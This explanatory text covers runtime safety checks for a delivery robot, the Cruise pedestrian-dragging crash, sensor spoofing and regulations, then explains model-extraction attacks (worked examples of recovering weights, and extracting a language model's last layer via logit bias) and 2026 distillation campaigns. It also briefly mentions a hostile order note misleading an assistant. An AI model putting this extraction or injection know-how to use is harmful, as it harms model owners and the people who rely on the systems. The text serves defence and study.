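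Verifying even the baseline controller can be hard if it has to do more than brake. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced advance verification with checks while the system runs. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex design for mobile robots with several baseline controllers to choose from. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and when the advanced controller had learned by imitation. Introducing faults is a good way to test how a system handles breakdowns, but it gives weaker evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who searches for the worst possible fault.

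Overruling the main controller too often is also dangerous. The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. Lift passengers, by contrast, can tolerate a door that reopens for no reason. The robot is more like the lift door, because a needless stop wastes only a few seconds. The firm can therefore accept many false alarms, as long as nobody in operations has the authority to shorten the 1.4 m when deliveries run late.

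### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the formula's assumptions are correct. On wet leaves the robot might brake at only 1 m/s², which raises its stopping distance to 2.4 m. The formula also assumes that the object ahead is stationary. A pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 m in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the robot needs 3.2 m to stop before they meet. If a child steps out from behind a van 0.8 m ahead, it is too late for any rule to prevent the collision, and the robot will hit the child at about 1.5 m/s. The firm can cover all three cases by using worst-case assumptions, but the robot would then have to drive very slowly past every parked van.

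An attacker can do more damage by tampering with the distance reading. Wang and colleagues list earlier research on deceiving or jamming cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If an attacker makes the robot's sensor read half a metre too far, the rule still works as designed, but the robot only starts to react when the pedestrian is 0.9 m away, and hits them at 1.4 m/s. If the reading is two metres too far, the robot doesn't brake before the collision. A mathematical proof that the rule is correct doesn't prevent this, because the proof assumes the reading is accurate.

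The usual remedy is to add a second sensor that works on a different principle, such as ultrasound alongside lidar, and have the rule use the shorter of the two distances. An attacker must then deceive both sensors to cause a collision, but needs only one false short reading to stop the robot. This trade-off makes sense if a stopped robot is safe. A bumper switch wired directly to the motor can still cut the power when both sensors are wrong, though only after contact.

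A rule that stops a robot when it gets too close to something won't prevent every harm. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most research of this kind deals with collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres, and not with whether a high-level command makes sense. If a hostile order note leads the assistant to send the robot to wait on a tram line, the stopping rule won't trigger, because nothing is in front of the robot. The firm needs a separate rule for where robots may wait, enforced by ordinary software that the assistant can't overrule.

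### Whether stopping is safe

Designs of this kind assume that the machine has a safe state, in which it poses no unreasonable risk. For a ground vehicle, that state is normally standing still. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, which involved no attacker, shows that this assumption is incomplete. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from reports that the operator, Cruise, had commissioned.

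A car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi's software had been tracking her but lost track of her during that first impact. It still detected something in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person, but too late to avoid her. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds.

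Up to this point the fallback had worked as intended, if slowly. But the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi drove off with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again, with a tyre on her legs, only because a wheel was spinning abnormally. She survived with severe injuries.

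The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be objectively minimal. The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Every component worked as designed, but nobody had specified what the car should do if a person was under it.

Staying put isn't always the right response to a collision. Before the Cruise crash, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about stopped robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that this criticism may be why Cruise programmed the immediate pull-over. Standing still can also be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing or with a wheel on somebody's leg. A vehicle with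 a faulty picture of its surroundings can't reliably determine which of these situations it is in.

Nothing required the taxi to wait before moving. Runtime assurance systems can be latched, which means that once the backup has taken over, the main controller doesn't get control back until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. Remote staff had connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, and saw and heard enough to know that it had hit someone, but it was already moving. Koopman concludes that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely, though it would have blocked a lane for a little longer.

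### Confirmation and delay

Asking a person before taking an irreversible action works only if the action can wait. The delivery firm could sort its irreversible actions as follows.

| Action | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | A needless stop | Automatic, with no confirmation |
| Changing tomorrow's delivery slot | The customer misses a parcel and rebooks | A message to the customer, who can change it back |
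| Opening the lid | A thief takes the parcel | A code that the customer enters at the robot |
| Moving after a collision | The robot drags or crushes somebody | A latched stop until a person has checked every camera |

Ordinary software, not the assistant, must ask the customer to confirm before the lid opens. If an attacker has misled the assistant, it may describe the action wrongly, and the customer will approve something other than what happens. The request should name the action in fixed words, such as "open the lid now".

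A delay helps when nobody is available to approve an action. If the assistant had to send an alert and wait ten minutes before opening a window, the owner would have a chance to cancel. This fails if the owner is asleep or on a plane, so for the most serious actions silence should count as a refusal. Someone must also have anticipated the action in order to require a delay. Cruise had remote staff on duty, but its design let the taxi decide when to wait for them.

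A person asked to confirm an action needs to see the information relevant to that decision. The first video clip that Cruise's remote staff received lasted three seconds and showed only the collision, although the woman's legs were visible in a side camera throughout. Even if the taxi had waited for confirmation, a careful operator would have needed to look at the side camera's view.

### Rules for vehicles, machinery and industrial plant

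ISO 26262 covers faults, and the Cruise taxi had none in that sense. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as specified but the specification or the sensing isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI components in road vehicles. Makers who follow it derive safety requirements for the model, manage the training data as part of the safety case, and keep monitoring the model on the road. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for subjects where practice is still developing. Car makers use ISO/SAE 21434 to address deliberate attacks, and Nassi and colleagues adapted it for their study of home assistants.

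The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is law and probably matters more to the delivery firm. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. It addresses security as part of machine safety more directly than the older directive did. Autonomous mobile machinery must also have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position.

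The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". That description fits a system that keeps learning after sale better than a classifier with fixed weights, and the firm would need advice on whether the requirement covers its robot. The question would be less pressing if the firm left the safety function to the distance rule, which involves no learning.

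In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for factories, power stations and waterworks. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The agencies want operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to plan for the AI's failure, with a way to bypass it. They also say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plants.

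The guidance is voluntary and doesn't cover pavements, but its advice on language models is easy to apply there. The delivery firm's assistant can suggest where a robot should wait, but it should have no connection to the brakes and no way to release a robot that has stopped after hitting something.

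## Copying a model through its query interface

A customer of the delivery firm's cloud interface can build a model similar to the robot's classifier by sending enough images and using the replies. Model extraction therefore doesn't require breaking into the firm's computers.

### Three kinds of copy

How good the copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants it for. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguish three goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019). The easiest is accuracy, which suits a competitor who wants a product to sell and needs a copy that labels street photographs correctly about as often as the original does. The second is fidelity, where the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. The hardest is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input, even random static that no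 camera would produce.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. Suppose the firm's classifier labels a child in a dinosaur costume as a dog. A competitor would prefer a copy that recognises the child, but someone planning an attack wants the copy to make the same mistake.

Queries alone can't reveal the exact weights of an ordinary neural network. In many networks, a designer can double all the numbers that feed into a neuron (one of the network's small units) and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing any answer. An attacker therefore can't tell from the answers which version the firm uses. This gives the firm little protection, because either version works equally well as a copy.

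Even a functionally equivalent copy can be infeasible to extract. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that return zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker might need an astronomical number of queries to find the inputs with nonzero outputs. But they constructed these networks to show how hard extraction can be, and a firm with a useful classifier can't rely on it being as hard to copy.

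### Solving for the parameters

The simplest model to copy is a logistic regression, a linear model that also adds a constant, called the bias, and turns the resulting score *s* into a probability *p*. With two inputs,

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The customer sees only *p*, but can reverse the second step, since *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Three queries then give away the whole model:

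| Input | Answer | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | The bias is −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | The first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.881 | 2 | The second weight is 2 − (−1) = 3 |

The attacker can now work out that the input (1, 1) has a score of 4 and a probability of 0.982, without paying for the query. A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, provided that none of the answers could be worked out from the others. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner collected or how long training took.

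Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried to copy models hosted on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. They trained the target models in their own accounts and attacked them using only the services' ordinary query functions. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. Copying one that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, partly because they first had to work out how Amazon was converting the inputs. Both copies gave the same answer as the original on every input the researchers tested.

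BigML's models were decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, such as whether a loan is above a certain amount. Each path through the questions ends in a label and a confidence score. Most paths end in a different score, so an attacker can use the score to identify the path instead of solving equations. The attacker changes one input at a time and notes where the score changes, which reveals the question and its threshold. BigML also accepted queries with some inputs missing. These stop partway through the tree and so reveal the questions in order.

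Tramèr and colleagues used incomplete queries to recover a credit-risk tree with 26 end points in 1,150 queries and under 11 minutes. Without incomplete queries, they needed 1,722. A customer who expected to make more than 1,150 predictions would have saved money by copying the tree first.

They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. Its equations could not be solved directly, so they trained a second network to reproduce its answers. After 11,125 queries, the copy matched the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

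### Where a neural network bends

Training a second network gives only an approximate copy. An attacker can copy many networks more exactly because their neurons apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. This makes the network's output a series of linear pieces that join wherever a neuron switches on or off. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recover the weights from these joins.

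Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and one of its neurons contributes 3 × max(0, 2*a* + 4*b* − 6) to the output. The attacker keeps *b* at 0, slowly raises *a*, and finds that the slope of the output changes suddenly at *a* = 3. The attacker then measures the slope on either side of this point and finds that it changes by 6 in the *a* direction and by 12 in the *b* direction, so the weight on *b* is twice the weight on *a*. The boundary where the neuron switches on passes through (3, 0), so it is the line *a* + 2*b* = 3.

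The attacker can now write the neuron's contribution as 6 × max(0, *a* + 2*b* − 3). These weights differ from the firm's but give the same function. Other neurons don't affect the measurement, because their slopes are the same on both sides of the join and cancel out.

By repeating this for every neuron and every input, the attacker finds the sizes of the first layer's weights, then uses further queries to find their signs. The attacker can then calculate what the first layer does to any input, remove its effect and start on the second layer. This gets harder with depth because the attacker has to work out which layer each join belongs to, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. Jagielski and colleagues' earlier version could only recover networks with one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output).

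Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters using about 3 million queries in less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 parts in 100 million. A deeper network with 4,000 parameters took about 370,000 queries, and its copy was even more precise.

Copying a model through its query interface resembles code-breaking, where an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted tries to work out the key. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers that resist such attacks. Neural networks are designed to be accurate, so it would be surprising if they happened to resist extraction.

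The attack relies on conditions that favour the attacker, who must know the network's architecture, be able to send any numbers as input, and see the raw output to about 16 significant digits. Carlini and colleagues believed they could relax every condition except the network's use of ReLU or another piecewise linear activation function.

Researchers have been working to remove these conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deal with attackers who don't know the architecture. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) deals with interfaces that return only a label. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau, Derbez, Fouque and Minaud presented a paper on networks with non-linear activations,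 which may have no sharp joins to look for.

It is less clear how well the label-only attacks scale. In 2024, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues described one whose running time they said grows only polynomially with network size, which would keep it manageable for larger networks. Ito, Miura and Todo have since questioned this.

The delivery firm's classifier probably has millions of parameters and returns scores to only a few decimal places, so exact recovery is not the firm's most urgent problem. An attacker would have to overcome both the model's size and the limited precision of its scores, and results on small networks give little indication of how hard that would be.

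### The last layer of a language model

Attacks of this kind are harder to use on large language models. The input is text, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount and measure the slope, and the models are far larger than any network extracted this way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore started with the last layer, which produces the output, rather than the first.

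Before a language model picks its next token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix *W* that turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* numbers and *z* is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. A model might have a hidden width *h* of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

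Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden width of two. The attacker sends three prompts and gets the score lists (3, 1, 4, 5), (1, 2, 3, 0) and (4, 3, 7, 5). The third list is the sum of the first two, so it adds nothing new. Any further list would also be a weighted sum of the first two, because the model computes every list from only two numbers. The attacker can therefore find the hidden width by collecting lists until new ones add nothing, then counting the lists that weren't weighted sums of earlier ones.

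With a real model, rounding errors make every new list add a tiny new direction. The attacker separates these from the real directions with a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 lists were enough. On GPT-2 Small, the method gave a width of 757 instead of the official 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

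The same lists reveal the last layer's weights, *W*, multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix *G*. The attacker can't determine *G* because a provider could multiply *W* by *G* and reverse the effect just before that layer without changing any score, as with the doubling and halving of a neuron's weights.

The researchers knew of no provider that returned complete score lists, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could add enough bias to four unlikely tokens to bring them into the top five alongside the token that was normally most likely, then subtract the bias to find their original scores relative to that token's. Each query gave four scores, so a complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries.

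With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

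OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

In a 7-billion-parameter model with the width and vocabulary given earlier, the last layer would hold about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach the one before it. But the width is a clue to a model's total size, which providers often keep secret. The attack was also the first to extract precise information about a production language model's weights.

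OpenAI and Google both responded by changing their interfaces in ways like those the researchers had suggested. One suggestion was to let customers use the bias or see log-probabilities, but not both in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack, but customers could no longer use the bias to steer the model's wording. The researchers also described a decoy, in which the provider adds fake dimensions of random noise. This made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide.

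Later work has looked at extracting more of the model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theory for a simpler class of language models, which includes the hidden Markov models used in early language processing. By November 2026, Wang, Lei and colleagues had also written a paper, cited in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), on extracting attention models. Attention is the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another, and Carlini and colleagues had listed it as one of the obstacles. Extracting it in isolation is still far from extracting a production model, which has many such layers and gives much less precise answers.

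### Less informative answers

The most direct defence is to return less information with each answer, for example by rounding the confidence scores. Rounding does little to protect the logistic regression above. To two decimal places, its three answers become 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, from which the attacker calculates a bias of −0.99 and weights of 1.99 and 2.99.

In tests by Tramèr and colleagues on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than attacks that used labels alone.

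Removing the scores helps more. Without scores, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to extract a two-class linear model, 50 times as many as with them. For small neural networks, around 108,000 queries gave a copy that matched 99% of test answers, and they doubted that an attacker would save any money by making that many queries. Jagielski and colleagues' method for directly recovering weights fails completely if the interface hides or alters the scores.

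Withholding confidence scores also makes the classifier less useful to honest customers. A company that uses it to sort photographs might want a person to check every image with a confidence below 95%, which it can't arrange without scores. Rounding the scores to two decimal places is a reasonable compromise, since few customers need a third.

Another approach is to train the network so that its weights are harder to recover. Kurian and Aysu presented what they called the first defence of this kind against cryptanalytic extraction. *Breaking TraintoDefend* describes an attack on it, and many defences against adversarial examples have also been attacked after publication.

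### Query budgets

Like ETSI, *AI Product Security* (Isaac and Reno, 2023) recommends limiting the rate of queries. It also recommends updating the model often, so that it changes before an attacker has finished copying it.

How much a daily query limit helps depends on the kind of copy the attacker wants. Suppose the delivery firm allows each account 10,000 images a day. An attack that needs 3 million queries would take about 300 days, and if the firm retrains its classifier every month, the attacker would be combining measurements from ten different models. An attacker who needs only 4,000 labelled images could collect them in less than a day.

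The limit also affects honest customers with many images, such as a city that wants to sort 50,000 street photographs. The firm could raise the limit for customers it has checked, but an attacker may pose as one. Attackers can also open several accounts. Carlini and colleagues note that to detect this, a provider would have to pool and compare all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

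### Detecting unusual queries

Some extraction attacks are easy to spot. An attacker looking for joins, for example, sends long series of nearly identical inputs, many of which look like random noise. A provider can measure how similar an account's queries are to each other and to normal traffic, and investigate accounts that stand out.

Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid detection by choosing all the queries in advance. If the attacker sends ordinary street photographs and trains a copy on the answers, the traffic looks just like a customer's. Carlini and colleagues add that detectors of this kind are often vulnerable to attack and need to improve a great deal to be reliable.

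Innocent customers can also look suspicious. Someone who uploads video frame by frame sends thousands of nearly identical images, and a customer who tests the classifier before buying will choose strange ones. Because extraction is rare, most alarms would probably be false, as with other attack detectors.

### Making each query cost more

The provider could charge more for each query, but this drives away customers as well as attackers. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a more selective approach in 2022. A user's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model. Ordinary customers should hardly notice the puzzles, while an attacker's computer has to do more and more work.

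The puzzles have the same weakness as detection. An attacker who sends ordinary photographs gets ordinary puzzles, while customers whose work is unusual get harder ones and may have less computing power than the attacker to solve them.

### Proving that a model is a copy

If the firm can't prevent copying, it might still be able to prove it afterwards, for example by putting a watermark in the model. The firm trains its classifier to give a particular wrong answer to a set of secret images, such as labelling any photograph with a small purple triangle in the corner as a kerb. If a competitor's classifier gives the same wrong answers, coincidence is unlikely. With 20 secret images and an independent one-in-ten chance of matching each by accident, the chance of matching all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰.

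A watermark of this kind is technically a backdoor. It is a bad idea for a robot, because anyone who learned the secret could make the robot misidentify a pedestrian by putting a purple triangle on them. The firm could limit the watermark to a separate model that it sells online, where it would slightly reduce accuracy for paying customers.

A copy may also not learn the watermark, because a thief who trains it on answers to ordinary photographs never sees the triangle. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed watermarks that are entangled with the main task, so that a copy is more likely to learn them. The thief can still try to remove the watermark by training the copy further.

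Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced in 2021, tests for copying without changing the original model. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on than on new ones, and a copy inherits some of this difference. The firm tests whether a suspected copy's predictions are unusually confident on the firm's private training images. Honest customers are unaffected, but the firm may have to show those images to whoever judges the dispute.

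Szyller and colleagues later found that the test could wrongly flag a model as stolen when its owner had trained it independently on similar data, and that a thief could avoid detection by using adversarial training on the copy. False accusations are a serious concern here, since two companies that photograph the same pavements will have very similar data.

Both methods also require the firm to find the copy and query it. They might help against someone who sells a rival service, if the law treats the copying as wrongful, but not against an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it to design a jacket pattern.

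### Useful answers are training data

All of these defences are weak against an attacker who sends ordinary queries and trains a model on the answers. Labels are often the expensive part of a training set, and a classifier supplies them in normal use.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how few answers an attacker needs from a model to copy it. Their target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.75% accuracy, trained on 50,000 labelled photographs. The attacker had the same photographs without the labels. Using a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, the attacker made a copy with 93.29% accuracy from 4,000 of the target's answers. With just 250 answers, the copy reached 87.98%, higher than an ordinary training method achieved with 4,000. At a penny an answer, 4,000 answers would cost £40.

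A larger experiment, against a classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram images, had a more modest result. The attacker used this target to label about 130,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a new network on them. The new network's top five guesses included the correct label for 84.8% of test images. The same network trained on ImageNet's own labels reached 83.5%, and the target reached 97.2%. So the target's answers were slightly better training data than human labels, but the copy was still much less accurate than the target. Returning only the five highest scores gave no protection, as the copy then reached 85.0%.

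Copies made this way also have limited fidelity. In a test with small images of clothing, copies agreed with the original on about 93.4% of ordinary images, even when the attacker had the original's exact training images. The remaining differences came from randomness in training, such as the starting weights and image order. On adversarial examples, agreement fell to about 67%. By contrast, when Jagielski and colleagues recovered a network's weights directly, every adversarial example that fooled the copy also fooled the original.

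A provider can therefore make exact copying very difficult by rounding its scores and limiting queries, but it can't make approximate copying that difficult without making its answers less useful. Companies that sell access to language models face the same problem on a much larger scale.

The delivery firm could sell access to a different classifier from the one on its robots, trained separately and on other data. A competitor could still copy the product, but the copy would be a less accurate guide to the robots' mistakes. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so the copy could still help an attacker, and the robots would still need their distance sensors.

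## Distilling frontier language models without permission

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. They call it adversarial distillation when somebody uses their model as a teacher without permission. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported large campaigns of this kind against their frontier (most capable) models, and the companies they named were Chinese.

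Distilling a language model uses the same basic method as copying a classifier by training on its answers, but a student model can learn far more from a language model's output than from a label.

### What a student learns from

The simplest training material is a collection of questions with the teacher's answers. The student learns to predict each answer one token at a time, and its developer adjusts its weights *θ*<sub>S</sub> to reduce the loss

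$$L(\theta_S) = -\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_S)$$

where *x*<sub>1:t</sub> is the text so far and *x*<sub>t+1</sub> is the token the teacher wrote next. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

A few thousand answers from a frontier model can make a useful training set. Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including research papers, patents and job advertisements. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for further training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team pays for an expensive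 answer once and can then reuse it.

A student model can learn more from a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers, than from the answer alone. Suppose a model is asked in which order a robot should make three deliveries, and it replies "B, C, A". A student can memorise that reply without getting any better at planning routes. The trace might run to 2,000 tokens and include a plan that starts with A, a check showing that the customer at B leaves at noon, and a new plan. Learning to predict all of those tokens also gives the student practice in checking plans and abandoning bad ones.

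This is why most providers now hide the traces and show customers only a summary. Distillers can ask the model for a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that gave the company's Claude model a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Such an account may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

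A teacher can also grade a student's answers for reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers to the same question, the teacher scores them, and training makes the student more likely to write answers like those that scored well. A score contains much less information than a trace, but it concerns the student's own mistakes. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, and describes distillers who have a model write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Hiding the traces doesn't prevent distillers from using a model to grade answers or write tasks.

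### How much the exact traces add

OpenAI tested the value of hidden reasoning traces in an internal study that it published on 20 November 2026. It trained two copies of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One copy received the final responses, tool use and reasoning summaries that a customer normally sees, while the other received the exact traces. OpenAI then gave both copies a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested how well they could attack software.

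The scores below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in programs such as those used in web browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test. The budget is how much text the student may write while working on a task, measured in tokens weighted by OpenAI.

| Test | Training | Budget | Score with summaries (%) | Score with exact traces (%) |
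|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Imitation only | About 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | Imitation, then reinforcement | About 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | Imitation, then reinforcement | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Imitation only | About 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Imitation, then reinforcement | About 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With the largest computation budget tested, the student trained on exact traces did better on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. With smaller budgets the advantage disappeared, and according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), this student did worse than the other after reinforcement learning. Perhaps it had learned to reason at length from the long traces and used up the smaller budgets before finishing, but that is a guess.

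Reinforcement learning also raised the scores more than the exact traces did. It took the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, while the student trained on exact traces reached 13.3% by imitation alone. A distiller who can't get the traces can therefore still make a lot of progress with practice tasks and a grader.

OpenAI concluded that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results support this when the student model can use a lot of computing power on each task, which a serious attacker would have. But the study covers only one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI plans to repeat it with others. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its traces secret.

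### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all treated the campaigns they had detected as breaches of their terms of service. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* covers Google's and OpenAI's first disclosures. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers the allegations that Anthropic and OpenAI each made in September. A dash in the table marks missing information.

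| Accuser and date | Accused | Accounts | Requests | Reply of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Companies and researchers, not named | — | Over 100,000 in one campaign | — |
| OpenAI, February | DeepSeek | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | About 24,000 in total | Over 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax | — |
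| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | In July, denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation |
| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot AI, for a core part of the activity | Over 4,000 on the two busiest days, over 15,000 in related activity | 16,000 on the two busiest days | The same denial in July |

Moonshot's denial came before both September disclosures, so it doesn't address their details. When US officials complained to Chinese regulators in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no specific commitments.

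*В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Хакер, summarises an allegation Anthropic made in September. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some Kimi users' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were talking to Kimi were getting Claude's answers. Moonshot then allegedly kept some of these conversations to train its own reasoning model. If this is true, a delivery firm whose customer assistant ran on Kimi could have unknowingly sent its customers' addresses to Anthropic.

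All of these figures come from the accusers, and outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February with high confidence, partly because account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. OpenAI was more cautious, and The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company is unsure whether all the operators belonged to a single group. OpenAI counted attempts to extract reasoning but didn't say how many succeeded.

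The campaigns' contribution to any finished product is also unclear. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. That was more than a week before the busiest days of the campaign OpenAI described, so requests made on those days can't have helped to train that release.

Outside researchers looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* in The Indian Express reports that they gave several open-weight models the first few words of a proprietary model's reasoning on each of 90 questions. Kimi K3 often continued much as the proprietary model had. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines, didn't show this similarity to Claude. The researchers warned that their result "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 could, for example, have picked up the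 style from Claude's text on the public web.

### Why limits on each account miss the campaigns

A provider that limits how much each customer can use will catch few of these campaigns. Anthropic's February figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts average about 670 exchanges per account. If spread over a month, that is 22 a day, which a programmer could easily reach in a morning.

Some accounts were busier than the average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 each. The later campaigns made fewer requests per account. The almost 300,000 requests that Anthropic reported in September come to about 56 per account over ten days, or fewer than six a day. On the two busiest days of the campaign against OpenAI, users averaged at most two requests a day. Even if a provider investigated every account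 that raised three alarms in a day, it would miss most of those users.

Many of the accounts belong to services that resell access to AI models. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests from ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Distillers can also change targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

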